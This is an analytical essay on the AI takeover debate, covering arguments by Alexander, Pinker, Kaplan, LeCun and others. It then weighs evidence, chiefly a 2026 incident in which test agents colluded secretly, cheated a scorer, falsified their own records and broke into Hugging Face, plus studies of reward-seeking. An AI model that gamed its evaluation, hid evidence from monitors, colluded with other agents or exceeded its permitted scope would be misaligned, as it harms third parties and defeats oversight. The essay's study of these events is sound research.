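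Alexander accepts that AI is still worse than people at some things and much better at others. He expects even its weak abilities to pass the human level as it keeps improving. Suppose that level is 100, and an AI scores 40 at guessing what a rival will do. If it gains 10 points a year, it reaches the human level in six years. If it gains 10 points in the first year and each later gain is half the previous year's, it never gets past 60. Past trends support Alexander's view, but they don't guarantee steady gains for every ability.

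Alexander's predictions have held up much better than Pinker's. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander expected later versions to stop making such mistakes, and Pinker didn't. GPT-4 did the sum easily, and Alexander says an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the motion of fluids. Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter.

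Pinker's point about observation and experiment holds up better. However clever a machine is, somebody still has to run a trial to find out whether a new drug works. But a machine doesn't have to be omniscient to overpower people. How much a lack of data would limit it depends partly on whether intelligence has diminishing returns, as the writer Richard Hanania has argued in correspondence with Pinker.

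### Whether a clever machine would want anything dangerous

Pinker also thinks that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. Natural selection gave humans both, he argues, but engineers have no reason to build the second into a clever tool. He has mocked the idea that such a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* replied that he seemed not to have understood instrumental convergence. Clark writes in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that this argument requires only competence aimed at a goal.

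Pinker's objection works well against film robots, and Yudkowsky made much the same objection to them in 2001. Pinker's objection is stronger if instrumental convergence is a weak idea. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026), writing from inside the effective altruism community, argues that the idea is too unclear to have predicted much about real AI. Anyone who rejects the idea needs another explanation of why a machine would seek power.

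Language models could acquire power-seeking behaviour in a way that Pinker's evolutionary argument doesn't cover, by learning from text by people who do compete for status and power. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, mentions a suggestion that models may even pick up ideas from the takeover plots in their training data. A model can imitate a trait without having evolved it. Whether imitation would amount to a lasting goal is a separate question, but the lack of an evolutionary history isn't enough to rule that out.

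Pinker also finds it odd that the paperclip maximiser is brilliant enough to defeat humanity yet has no sense of proportion about paperclips. In *Enlightenment Now* he argued that intelligence consists of weighing conflicting goals, so this ability is not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He added that the story requires engineers who can build an all-powerful machine but are foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it.

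Bostrom's definition of intelligence gets round part of this, since he means only skill at finding means to ends. A more interesting issue is whether a machine with many goals would be less dangerous than a machine with one. Suppose an AI divides its resources among several goals. It gives goal i a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If each goal benefits less and less from extra resources, the AI might maximise

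Σ wᵢ log xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the share of resources that goes to goal i. The best division is then xᵢ = wᵢ. An AI that gave human welfare a weight of 1% would leave people 1% of everything, which could be more than enough if it controlled the solar system. If the benefits never tail off, the AI maximises Σ wᵢxᵢ instead, so it gives everything to the goal with the largest weight. Under either formula, people get nothing if their weight is zero.

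Pinker is right that single-mindedness makes the paperclip story worse than it has to be. But a machine with a hundred goals is no safer if none of them concerns people, and the calculation leaves out any reason the machine might have to stop people from interfering.

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with an ending of "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project scenario that Alexander co-wrote. A superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment. It brings them cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, then kills them with biological weapons in mid-2030 because they are in the way of its factories. This scenario doesn't depend on the AI being fixated on one product. Pinker points out that 2027, the forecasters' most likely year, was only about six weeks away. However, that was their forecast for the arrival of superhuman AI. The killing comes three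 years later, so a 2027 without a catastrophe won't refute the story.

Pinker dismisses numerical estimates of the probability of extinction, such as Alexander's of between one in five and one in three. He calls such figures "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of their exchange. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a similar criticism in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She compares a forecast by nine experts, who put the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, with a study that put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. That study included 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction).

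The two groups answered different questions, but a gap that large is still a good reason to doubt that anybody knows. Véliz suspects the superforecasters are closer to the truth. But if people are as clueless as she says, their 0.38% is also just a feeling expressed as a precise number, and nobody should take much comfort from it. The superforecasters also gave their figures in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

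### Safety as ordinary engineering

Pinker takes some AI risks seriously, which IT之家 lists as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents. He thinks careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, would reduce these risks, and that doom stories do nothing to reduce them. In 2018 he expected people to develop AI as they do other technologies, step by step, testing it before use and continuing to adjust it.

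He has since conceded that he did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products. He finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it. His admission about recklessness weakens his argument more than the one about language models, because the good record of safety engineering in other industries does not reassure us if AI companies don't practise it. Aircraft are safe because investigators can demand evidence after a crash and regulators can ground a fleet.

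Pinker can answer that governments should then make them practise it. Robbins says his proposals include liability for harm and a state-backed self-regulatory body. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and in June he also called for better safety research and an international agreement to slow development. Robbins remarks that both men consider AI dangerous, want it regulated and oppose a ban, though she adds that Alexander would accept a permanent ban on smarter-than-human minds if alignment research falls short. Their positions on the next few years are closer than their tone suggests. They differ mostly over what to do if the ordinary methods stop working, which Alexander fears and Pinker doesn't expect.

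### Kaplan and LeCun

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, is harder for Alexander to rebut than Pinker is. Kaplan thinks companies may already have built something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, so a more capable model wouldn't prove him wrong. He denies that capability leads to takeover. He told Mounk that this is a "made-up risk" from science fiction, which he can't rule out completely, but he can't rule out an alien landing either. The comparison isn't very good, because companies are spending money to build more capable AI and nobody is spending money to bring aliens here. Kaplan also told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the fear of an uprising is "complete and absolute nonsense".

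Kaplan's account of the OpenAI incident is more useful. He explains that OpenAI ran one program, which started many copies of itself so that each could work on a different test problem. Newspaper readers could easily imagine a thousand criminals plotting an escape instead. The company had switched off its safety controls to see what the model could do, which he considers reasonable. He compares this to cutting a car's brake line in a test, after which nobody should be surprised if the car crashes. In his view, OpenAI's mistake was a badly designed test environment, and saying that agents "broke out" excuses the people responsible.

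Kaplan is right to hold OpenAI responsible. But unlike a car without brakes, the agents looked for a way through. Weak restrictions explain how they got past, but not why they kept testing those restrictions or tried to hide their cheating. It isn't reassuring either that the agents were copies of one program, because they would all share any bad tendency it had.

Kaplan would treat AI agents like any other product that can hurt people in ways its maker didn't expect, such as a toy that a child can swallow. Courts can apply product liability without deciding whether an AI has intentions, so this approach avoids much of the philosophical argument. Liability would probably lead to better testing, but it works less well for a disaster so large that the company could never pay for the damage.

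Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, also rejects the argument that an intelligent system would try to take over. He often points out that orangutans are nearly as clever as people but are solitary and have little interest in dominating anyone. He also thinks language models are the wrong way to reach human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and understand very little about the physical world. In 2024 he said that before people worry about controlling systems much smarter than themselves, they should have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

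That remark now looks wrong if applied to mathematics, though LeCun meant abilities such as planning movements and predicting what objects will do. He still holds the underlying view. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build "world models", systems that learn to predict what happens in their surroundings. He wants future machines to plan how to meet objectives that engineers set, within guardrails the machines can't override.

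People would specify such a machine's goals directly, so it would be more like the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2001 than today's models are. LeCun thinks specifying the goals directly makes the machine controllable. It would also bring back the old problem of choosing the right goals to specify, which he thinks engineers can solve as they build, just as they made jet engines reliable only after inventing them.

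### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the most developed alternative to the takeover story in April 2025. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades, with people in charge throughout. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use the products. Invention can be very fast, but the other two steps are slow because people have to reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after the first central power station opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

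Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system will have to prove itself on minor decisions before anyone trusts it with major ones, and that one prone to paperclip-style mistakes would fail early.

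They also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People can keep a capable system weak, they argue, by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and making it stop automatically when something looks wrong. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI. They don't claim to have proved that a misaligned AI could never cause a catastrophe, but they call the danger speculative, and prefer measures that help society absorb many kinds of shock to measures that keep powerful AI in a few hands.

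Alexander gives this view some weight. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 25% chance that it will arrive after 2045, partly because intelligent people such as Narayanan and Kapoor think that possible. He also expects adoption to take time, with only even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. He notes that the personal computer took about twenty years to spread through most workplaces. Expecting slow adoption therefore doesn't by itself distinguish his critics' view from his.

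The OpenAI incident is also a problem for their argument because the agents broke into Hugging Face during training and evaluation, when no customer was using them. A hospital's caution protects its patients from a bad product, but it does nothing about a model loose in the developer's own network. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods of control would still apply there, but by most accounts OpenAI had implemented them poorly. Their prediction that people will keep capable systems under close control is therefore partly a recommendation, which companies may not follow.

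In a companion piece in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant or predictable. Two months later, they and several of the people behind "AI 2027" published a list of points on which they agreed, including that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that the results would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen soon. The disagreement is therefore more about timing than about what a superintelligence would be like.

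### The charge that the story serves the industry

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, and many people in AI policy criticised it bitterly. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) interprets this as a conflict of identities between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and those most concerned about its future power. The conflict returned in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and soon afterwards the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower development.

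An essay in the British magazine Prospect criticises journalists for hardly asking where these warnings came from. It argues that technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that warning people the product might kill everybody fits this myth very well. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects that reporters treat people in the industry as the experts, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and put everyone else in the "sceptics box". Someone who can train a model may know very little about labour, law or how governments work.

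Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that lawmakers who build rules around a "future fantasy" will overlook who has power now and neglect the hard work of governing existing technology. Prospect's list of present harms, none of which requires a machine takeover, includes the theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres, the hidden human work of preparing data and job losses.

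Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk is convenient for tech executives because it helps them avoid questions about the harm their products already do. The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on whether the executives are sincere, which she doesn't claim to know. She also finds the timing suspicious, since opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines at the time. She notes that the people who profit from the AI boom would probably also profit from investment in AI safety.

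All of this could be true and the danger could still be real. Insurance companies profit when people fear floods, and floods still happen. But a motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a 90% chance that company heads would issue warnings if it were. If they think there is a 20% chance that company heads would also warn when there was no danger, hearing the warning should raise their estimate from 10% to about 33%. If they put that chance at 80%, because warnings are good publicity, their estimate should rise only to about 11%. The marketing theory removes nearly all of the warning's value as evidence, but it gives no reason to go below the original 10%.

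Critics need arguments about AI to show that the danger is a fantasy, and Prospect offers one. It describes AGI as an arbitrary collection of abilities that companies chose because they are measurable and profitable, leaving out things like empathy. The essay adds that the real successes come from systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes. This argument resembles Pinker's view of intelligence and has the same weakness. An agent can break into a company's servers without empathy, and the agents that did so ran on general-purpose models.

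The marketing theory also fits some of the facts badly. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mounk interviews a biographer of Hassabis who says that two of DeepMind's founders met at a safety lecture, and that Musk was already saying in 2012 that AI terrified him. They were worried years before they had a chatbot to sell, which suggests they were sincere. They could still be wrong, and Lennard's argument doesn't require them to be insincere.

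A more serious difficulty for the critics is that many people who take the danger seriously want to restrain these companies or close down their most important projects. MIRI wants governments to halt the work. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari demands that Congress rein in the leading companies, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. These demands are hard to explain as marketing. Milder regulation might suit large companies, because they can afford the paperwork and smaller rivals can't. The critics therefore have a better case against voluntary pledges and licensing schemes than against a ban.

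Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025, participants who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. They remained more concerned about the immediate harms. Lennard's own observation that opposition to data centres was growing during months of headlines about extinction fits these results.

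Stilgoe worries mainly about legislators, and a survey can't show how they spend their time. A committee that spends a year on superintelligence may well have less time for copyright. But some measures address both current harms and loss of control. Independent inspectors with access to a company's records could look for biased decisions as well as agents that evade controls, and liability would apply to either. A limit on computing power, however, would do little for an artist whose work a company has already used.

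Véliz's view shows that the two concerns can go together. She doubts the forecasts of doom and thinks they may be partly marketing. She also compares technology executives to the bankers of 2008, because they gamble with other people's lives more than their own. Her complaint would be even more serious if the forecasts turned out to be right.

### What would count against each view

Of the critics, Narayanan and Kapoor have given their opponents the most claims to test. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander lists political forecasting among the skills that have improved with each generation of models, so the forecasting prediction may already be in doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor have also conceded that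 strong AGI in widespread use within the next few years would not be normal.

Pinker thinks people should bet on verifiable predictions rather than on who wins over an audience. He has already revised his views on what language models can do and how AI companies behave. His remaining objections concern goals, so another impressive theorem shouldn't change his mind much, but a well-documented case of an agent seeking power for its own later use without being prompted should. Kaplan's explanation of the OpenAI incident would also be hard to defend if agents did something similar in a well-built test environment.

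Alexander has said he would expect AGI later if progress stalled, if AI proved unable to learn on the job, or if a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 slowed research more than he expects. Those developments would give people more time, but they wouldn't show that a superintelligence would be safe once it arrived.

Lennard's claim is harder to test. She holds that the talk is convenient whatever anyone believes, so evidence about the executives' sincerity could not count against it. Stilgoe's claim could fail if lawmakers who worry about extinction also passed strong rules on data, labour and market power, since the distraction would then be much smaller than he feared.

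## Do trained systems pursue goals of their own?

MIRI expects training to give AI systems goals that nobody chose, while Pinker sees no reason for a clever tool to have goals of its own. Before 2026, both sides argued mostly from analogies and from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave them a real case, and outside investigators read what the agents wrote while carrying it out.

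### The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use it to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. The company had loosened its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and started tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

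METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used anything else. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, though they hadn't meant to set impossible tasks.

Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have just submitted the flag, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how an agent had obtained it. But some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and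 concluded that the scorer would check this too.

Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that most of these were looking for clues about how the scorer worked, although early reports said they wanted the answers. Others tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained successful falsifications, all of them small tests.

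The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI based its September brief on this investigation, the two companies' disclosures and wider research. Common Dreams quotes the panel as saying that the agents "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned", which was to cheat on the evaluation and conceal the evidence.

According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the intruders reached several credentials and some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day.

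OpenAI could have noticed the problem much sooner. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI also found that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company hadn't been running that kind of monitor on these tests.

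### A misaligned agent or an open door

Bengio's three conditions for losing control are a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Nobody seriously doubts the capability in this case. The disagreement is about how much to attribute to the goal and how much to the environment.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, blames the models' environment for their escape, which she writes happened "because someone left the door open". She argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and then described the failure in a way that advertised its product. She quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the episode a containment failure "with the safeties turned off". Klonick worries that Congress will respond with kill switches for overpowerful machines,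 when she thinks the actual problem calls for mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to third parties.

Klonick wrote four weeks before the investigators published their findings, which fit her account of the company better than her account of the agents. Weak containment, like the missing brakes in Kaplan's car analogy, explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company that had nothing to do with their tasks.

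Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, explained the model's behaviour to Scientific American: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Justin Cappos similarly says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless someone trains them not to. But OpenAI's instructions ruled out every method except one, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, then joined it anyway. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that the behaviour was "rogue" in the sense of being far from what OpenAI intended, which doesn't require the model to have developed malicious goals.

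In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander replies that an AI "only doing what it was told" is exactly what people meant by misalignment, and the paperclip maximiser also does what it was told. He is right about the history of the idea, but this makes "misaligned" a broad term. OpenAI gave its agents the goal of passing the test. They tried to pass without the skill the test was supposed to measure, which falls somewhere between taking an order too far and having a goal of one's own.

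The best evidence for Klonick's side comes from an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. It repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A goal that largely disappears when the surroundings change isn't much like the deep alien drive that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But the result also shows how much a company depends on those instructions and software, which OpenAI had left out of the first test.

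Companies other than OpenAI have had this problem too. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* lists three escapes from test environments by Anthropic's Claude models and one breach of another company by a Meta model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos used fake accounts imitating real people to gain access to a service, then tried to hide what it had done. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that such incidents illustrate an alignment problem, but he doesn't think they amount to a science-fiction loss of control, and he suspects the companies enjoy the publicity. Similar behaviour at several companies makes one careless team a less likely explanation, though all of them may build their test environments badly.

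Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was much more pessimistic in a personal essay. Six months earlier, the typical publicised case of cheating involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file, whereas this one involved over a thousand agents working for days on shared projects. She wrote that it felt more than halfway from those earlier cases to an AI takeover that starts with the AI company itself. She thinks that after another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, agents could be motivated to maintain a hidden deployment inside a company, and she expects them to be capable of one within about six months. She also thinks this case might be the last clear warning, because later agents could hide better.

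"Halfway" is an impression, since nobody knows how far there is to go or whether the remaining steps are as easy as the earlier ones. But Cotra has a good argument about concealment. The agents developed ways to falsify records to fool an automatic scorer, and the same methods altered the transcripts that human investigators later read. Agents trying to fool people could build on those methods.

### What the agents seemed to want

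The agents wrote out their reasoning, so the investigators could look for motives as well as actions. Most of what they found concerned the score. Agents argued at length about what the scorer would accept, and in the cases METR saw, those that falsified records always gave fooling the scorer as their reason. In his summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the worst examples was an agent that submitted a malicious change to some code with a misleading description. Platformer also notes that the investigators found only three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

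But a simple wish for a high score doesn't explain everything, because many of the projects relied on agents that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something. Recruiters on the message board looked for agents with little time left and pressured them to volunteer. Some volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. Others reasoned that an experiment wouldn't benefit them but went ahead because it would help their "peers".

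One agent was less generous. It had prepared an experiment that might have revealed more about the scorer, but cancelled it after estimating that the result would matter in fewer than 5% of cases, while the risk to its own task might be above 20%.

OpenAI thinks the cooperation began as a side effect of training. It trains some models to work in teams, and it found rare cases in which agents without team tools had communicated through other channels during training. If OpenAI is right, the agents were applying something useful they had learned to a situation where it wasn't appropriate, and loyalty to other AIs isn't needed to explain their cooperation.

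Some agents refused to take part. One read about the attack, wrote that it was clearly unethical and left. Another wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused, but carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Since nearly all the agents ran on the same model, these differences are hard to explain by a single fixed goal inside it. They look more like the result of competing tendencies, with the messages an agent had just read partly determining which one it acted on.

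The evidence about motives has serious limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. METR also couldn't question the main model.

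### Twenty-two incidents

A larger set of cases makes it easier to separate what agents try from what their surroundings permit. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. He treats a task as a series of attempts. On each attempt the agent may finish the task properly, stop safely, do something outside its permitted scope, or carry on. The probability of an out-of-scope effect on one attempt is

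e = a × b,

where a is the probability that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the probability that the environment lets it succeed.

Suppose an agent with an impossible task does something out of scope on 1% of its attempts, and half of those actions work. Then e, the chance that an out-of-scope action works on any given attempt, is 0.5%, and the chance that at least one works in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the agent also has a 5% chance on every attempt of giving up and telling someone, the figure falls to about 9%, because the agent will usually stop first.

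In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed the out-of-scope effect. This high share is unsurprising, because companies mostly notice and report attempts that had some effect, and an attempt can't have one unless the environment allows it. The figure doesn't show how many attempts good barriers stopped. Nor is it evidence that the agents weren't at fault, because b matters only when an agent tries something. Still, halving b reduces the danger as much as halving a does, so a company that can't train away the attempts can at least improve the barriers. Bouke adds that the two factors aren't fully independent properties of the agent and its environment, since what an agent tries depends on what it finds there.

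His findings about stopping say more about the agents. In thirteen of the incidents they continued when they could have stopped, and six incidents involved tasks that nobody could complete within the rules. OpenAI's figures show the same pattern. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

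(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved before. In a benchmark that Bouke cites, giving agents a way to abandon an impossible task cut cheating from 54% to 9%.

Judging by these numbers, agents seem to cheat mostly when honest work fails. An agent that wanted freedom or power for its own sake would have no reason to cheat more on hard tasks, and an option to give up wouldn't satisfy it. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken. If cheating remained common after that, there would be a stronger case that agents have a more independent goal.

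Bouke's method can't yet measure a and b across the field. Only 20 of the 102 evaluations recorded both safe stopping and out-of-scope effects or rule violations, and none reported everything his model requires. A test that reports a single cheating rate can't show whether the agents were unusually determined or the barriers unusually weak.

### What the laboratory studies add

Researchers had been testing for dangerous tendencies long before the summer of 2026. Risto Uuk and five co-authors judged the quality of that work in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They took 19 recent studies of eight properties that an AI might need to escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and asked three things about each result:

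- Construct validity is about whether a test measures what it claims to. A model that appears to deceive people might only be repeating a pattern from its training text.
- Content validity is about whether the test covers the whole property or just a narrow part of it.
- External validity is about whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

Three of them scored every result separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. A result with an "insufficient" score on any of the three counted as speculative. Mostly cautionary scores made a property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the result supported it or counted against it. Mostly good scores would have made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

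They rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible: agency, goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training situations but not new ones), persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception. They rated situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in) weakly implausible, and judged the evidence on autonomous replication speculative. They rated loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible".

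That phrase refers to the quality of the evidence, and weak evidence of a danger doesn't make the danger unlikely. The low grades came mostly from weaknesses in the experiments rather than from experiments that looked for a dangerous property and failed to find it. No study scored highly on external validity. For the most dangerous properties this may be unavoidable, because researchers can't responsibly test whether a model would escape by letting it try in the real world.

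The selection of studies probably made the evidence look stronger than it is. Uuk and his co-authors chose some studies for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. Half of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so a bias towards alarm can't easily explain their cautious verdict.

The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it is of limited use for judging the ones that broke into Hugging Face. The incident provides some of what the older studies lacked, because nobody had designed ExploitGym to make agents conspire or falsify records, but it offers no comparison. To learn what a model is aiming at, researchers need to change one thing and run the model again, as they can in an experiment.

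### Measuring whether a model aims at the score

A model whose goal is to do what its developers intended behaves the same as one whose goal is its grader's approval, as long as the grader approves of the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 that the company saved during training, before any safety training.

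They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
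|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was about as likely to break the promise before it saw any documents as after it learned that the grader rewards finishing. When it believed instead that the grader rewards honesty, it was honest. It is somewhat encouraging that changing a belief improved the behaviour so much. But the model was honest because it expected a reward, so nobody could rely on it to be honest where it expected no grader or a careless one.

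A second experiment used trivial preferences, such as double or single quotation marks in code. As training progressed, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the results hardly changed during training, so later versions had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, and not just to any preference they had read about. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat. These shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

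These results are the clearest support so far for Christiano's theory that training teaches models to pursue scores. They come from one older model without safety training and another that was trained to cheat, so they don't show how strong the tendency is in the products people use. Newer models are also harder to test this way. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's style for that reason.

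Developers don't have to reward such a tendency deliberately for it to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how natural selection changes a trait. In its simplest form, the change in the share of attempts that show a trait is

Δz̄ = Cov(r, z) / r̄,

where r is an attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward, and z is 1 if the attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and three succeed. Two of the successes and one of the failures include a search for hints about the grader, so the trait appears in 3/8 of the attempts. The covariance is 2/8 − (3/8 × 3/8), or about 0.11, and dividing by 3/8 gives about 0.29. The trait's share rises from 0.375 to about 0.67, which is its share among the successes. Real training takes much smaller steps in the same direction.

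*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a simple simulation in which a trait had no effect on the reward. Training still made the trait more common if it appeared more often in good actions than in bad ones, and less common if it appeared more often in bad actions. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread. This answers part of Pinker's objection, because training can spread a tendency that no engineer wanted and that the reward doesn't measure.

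Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, predict that more varied training with the same computing power will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. If developers run a thousand training attempts in a single environment, a trick that works only there has a thousand chances to earn a reward. If they spread the attempts over a thousand environments, each local trick gets one chance, while working out what the grader rewards may succeed in all of them. Variety is the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, and X-rays from many hospitals would teach a model to ignore a hospital's watermark. Variety wouldn't teach a model to ignore the grader, however, because attending to the grader can help in every environment.

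### Telling a goal from a habit

A habit is a response that training has strengthened and that certain situations trigger, whether or not it achieves anything. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated requests, apparently because calculator use had been rewarded in training. A system with a goal, by contrast, changes its behaviour when circumstances change so that it still reaches the same result.

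By that standard, the agents at OpenAI had a goal, at least while they were running, because they divided the work between them and tried another approach when one failed. The late version of o3 also meets the standard, because it changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed. It is harder to tell whether such a goal is stable, meaning that it lasts from one task to the next and survives attempts to train it away.

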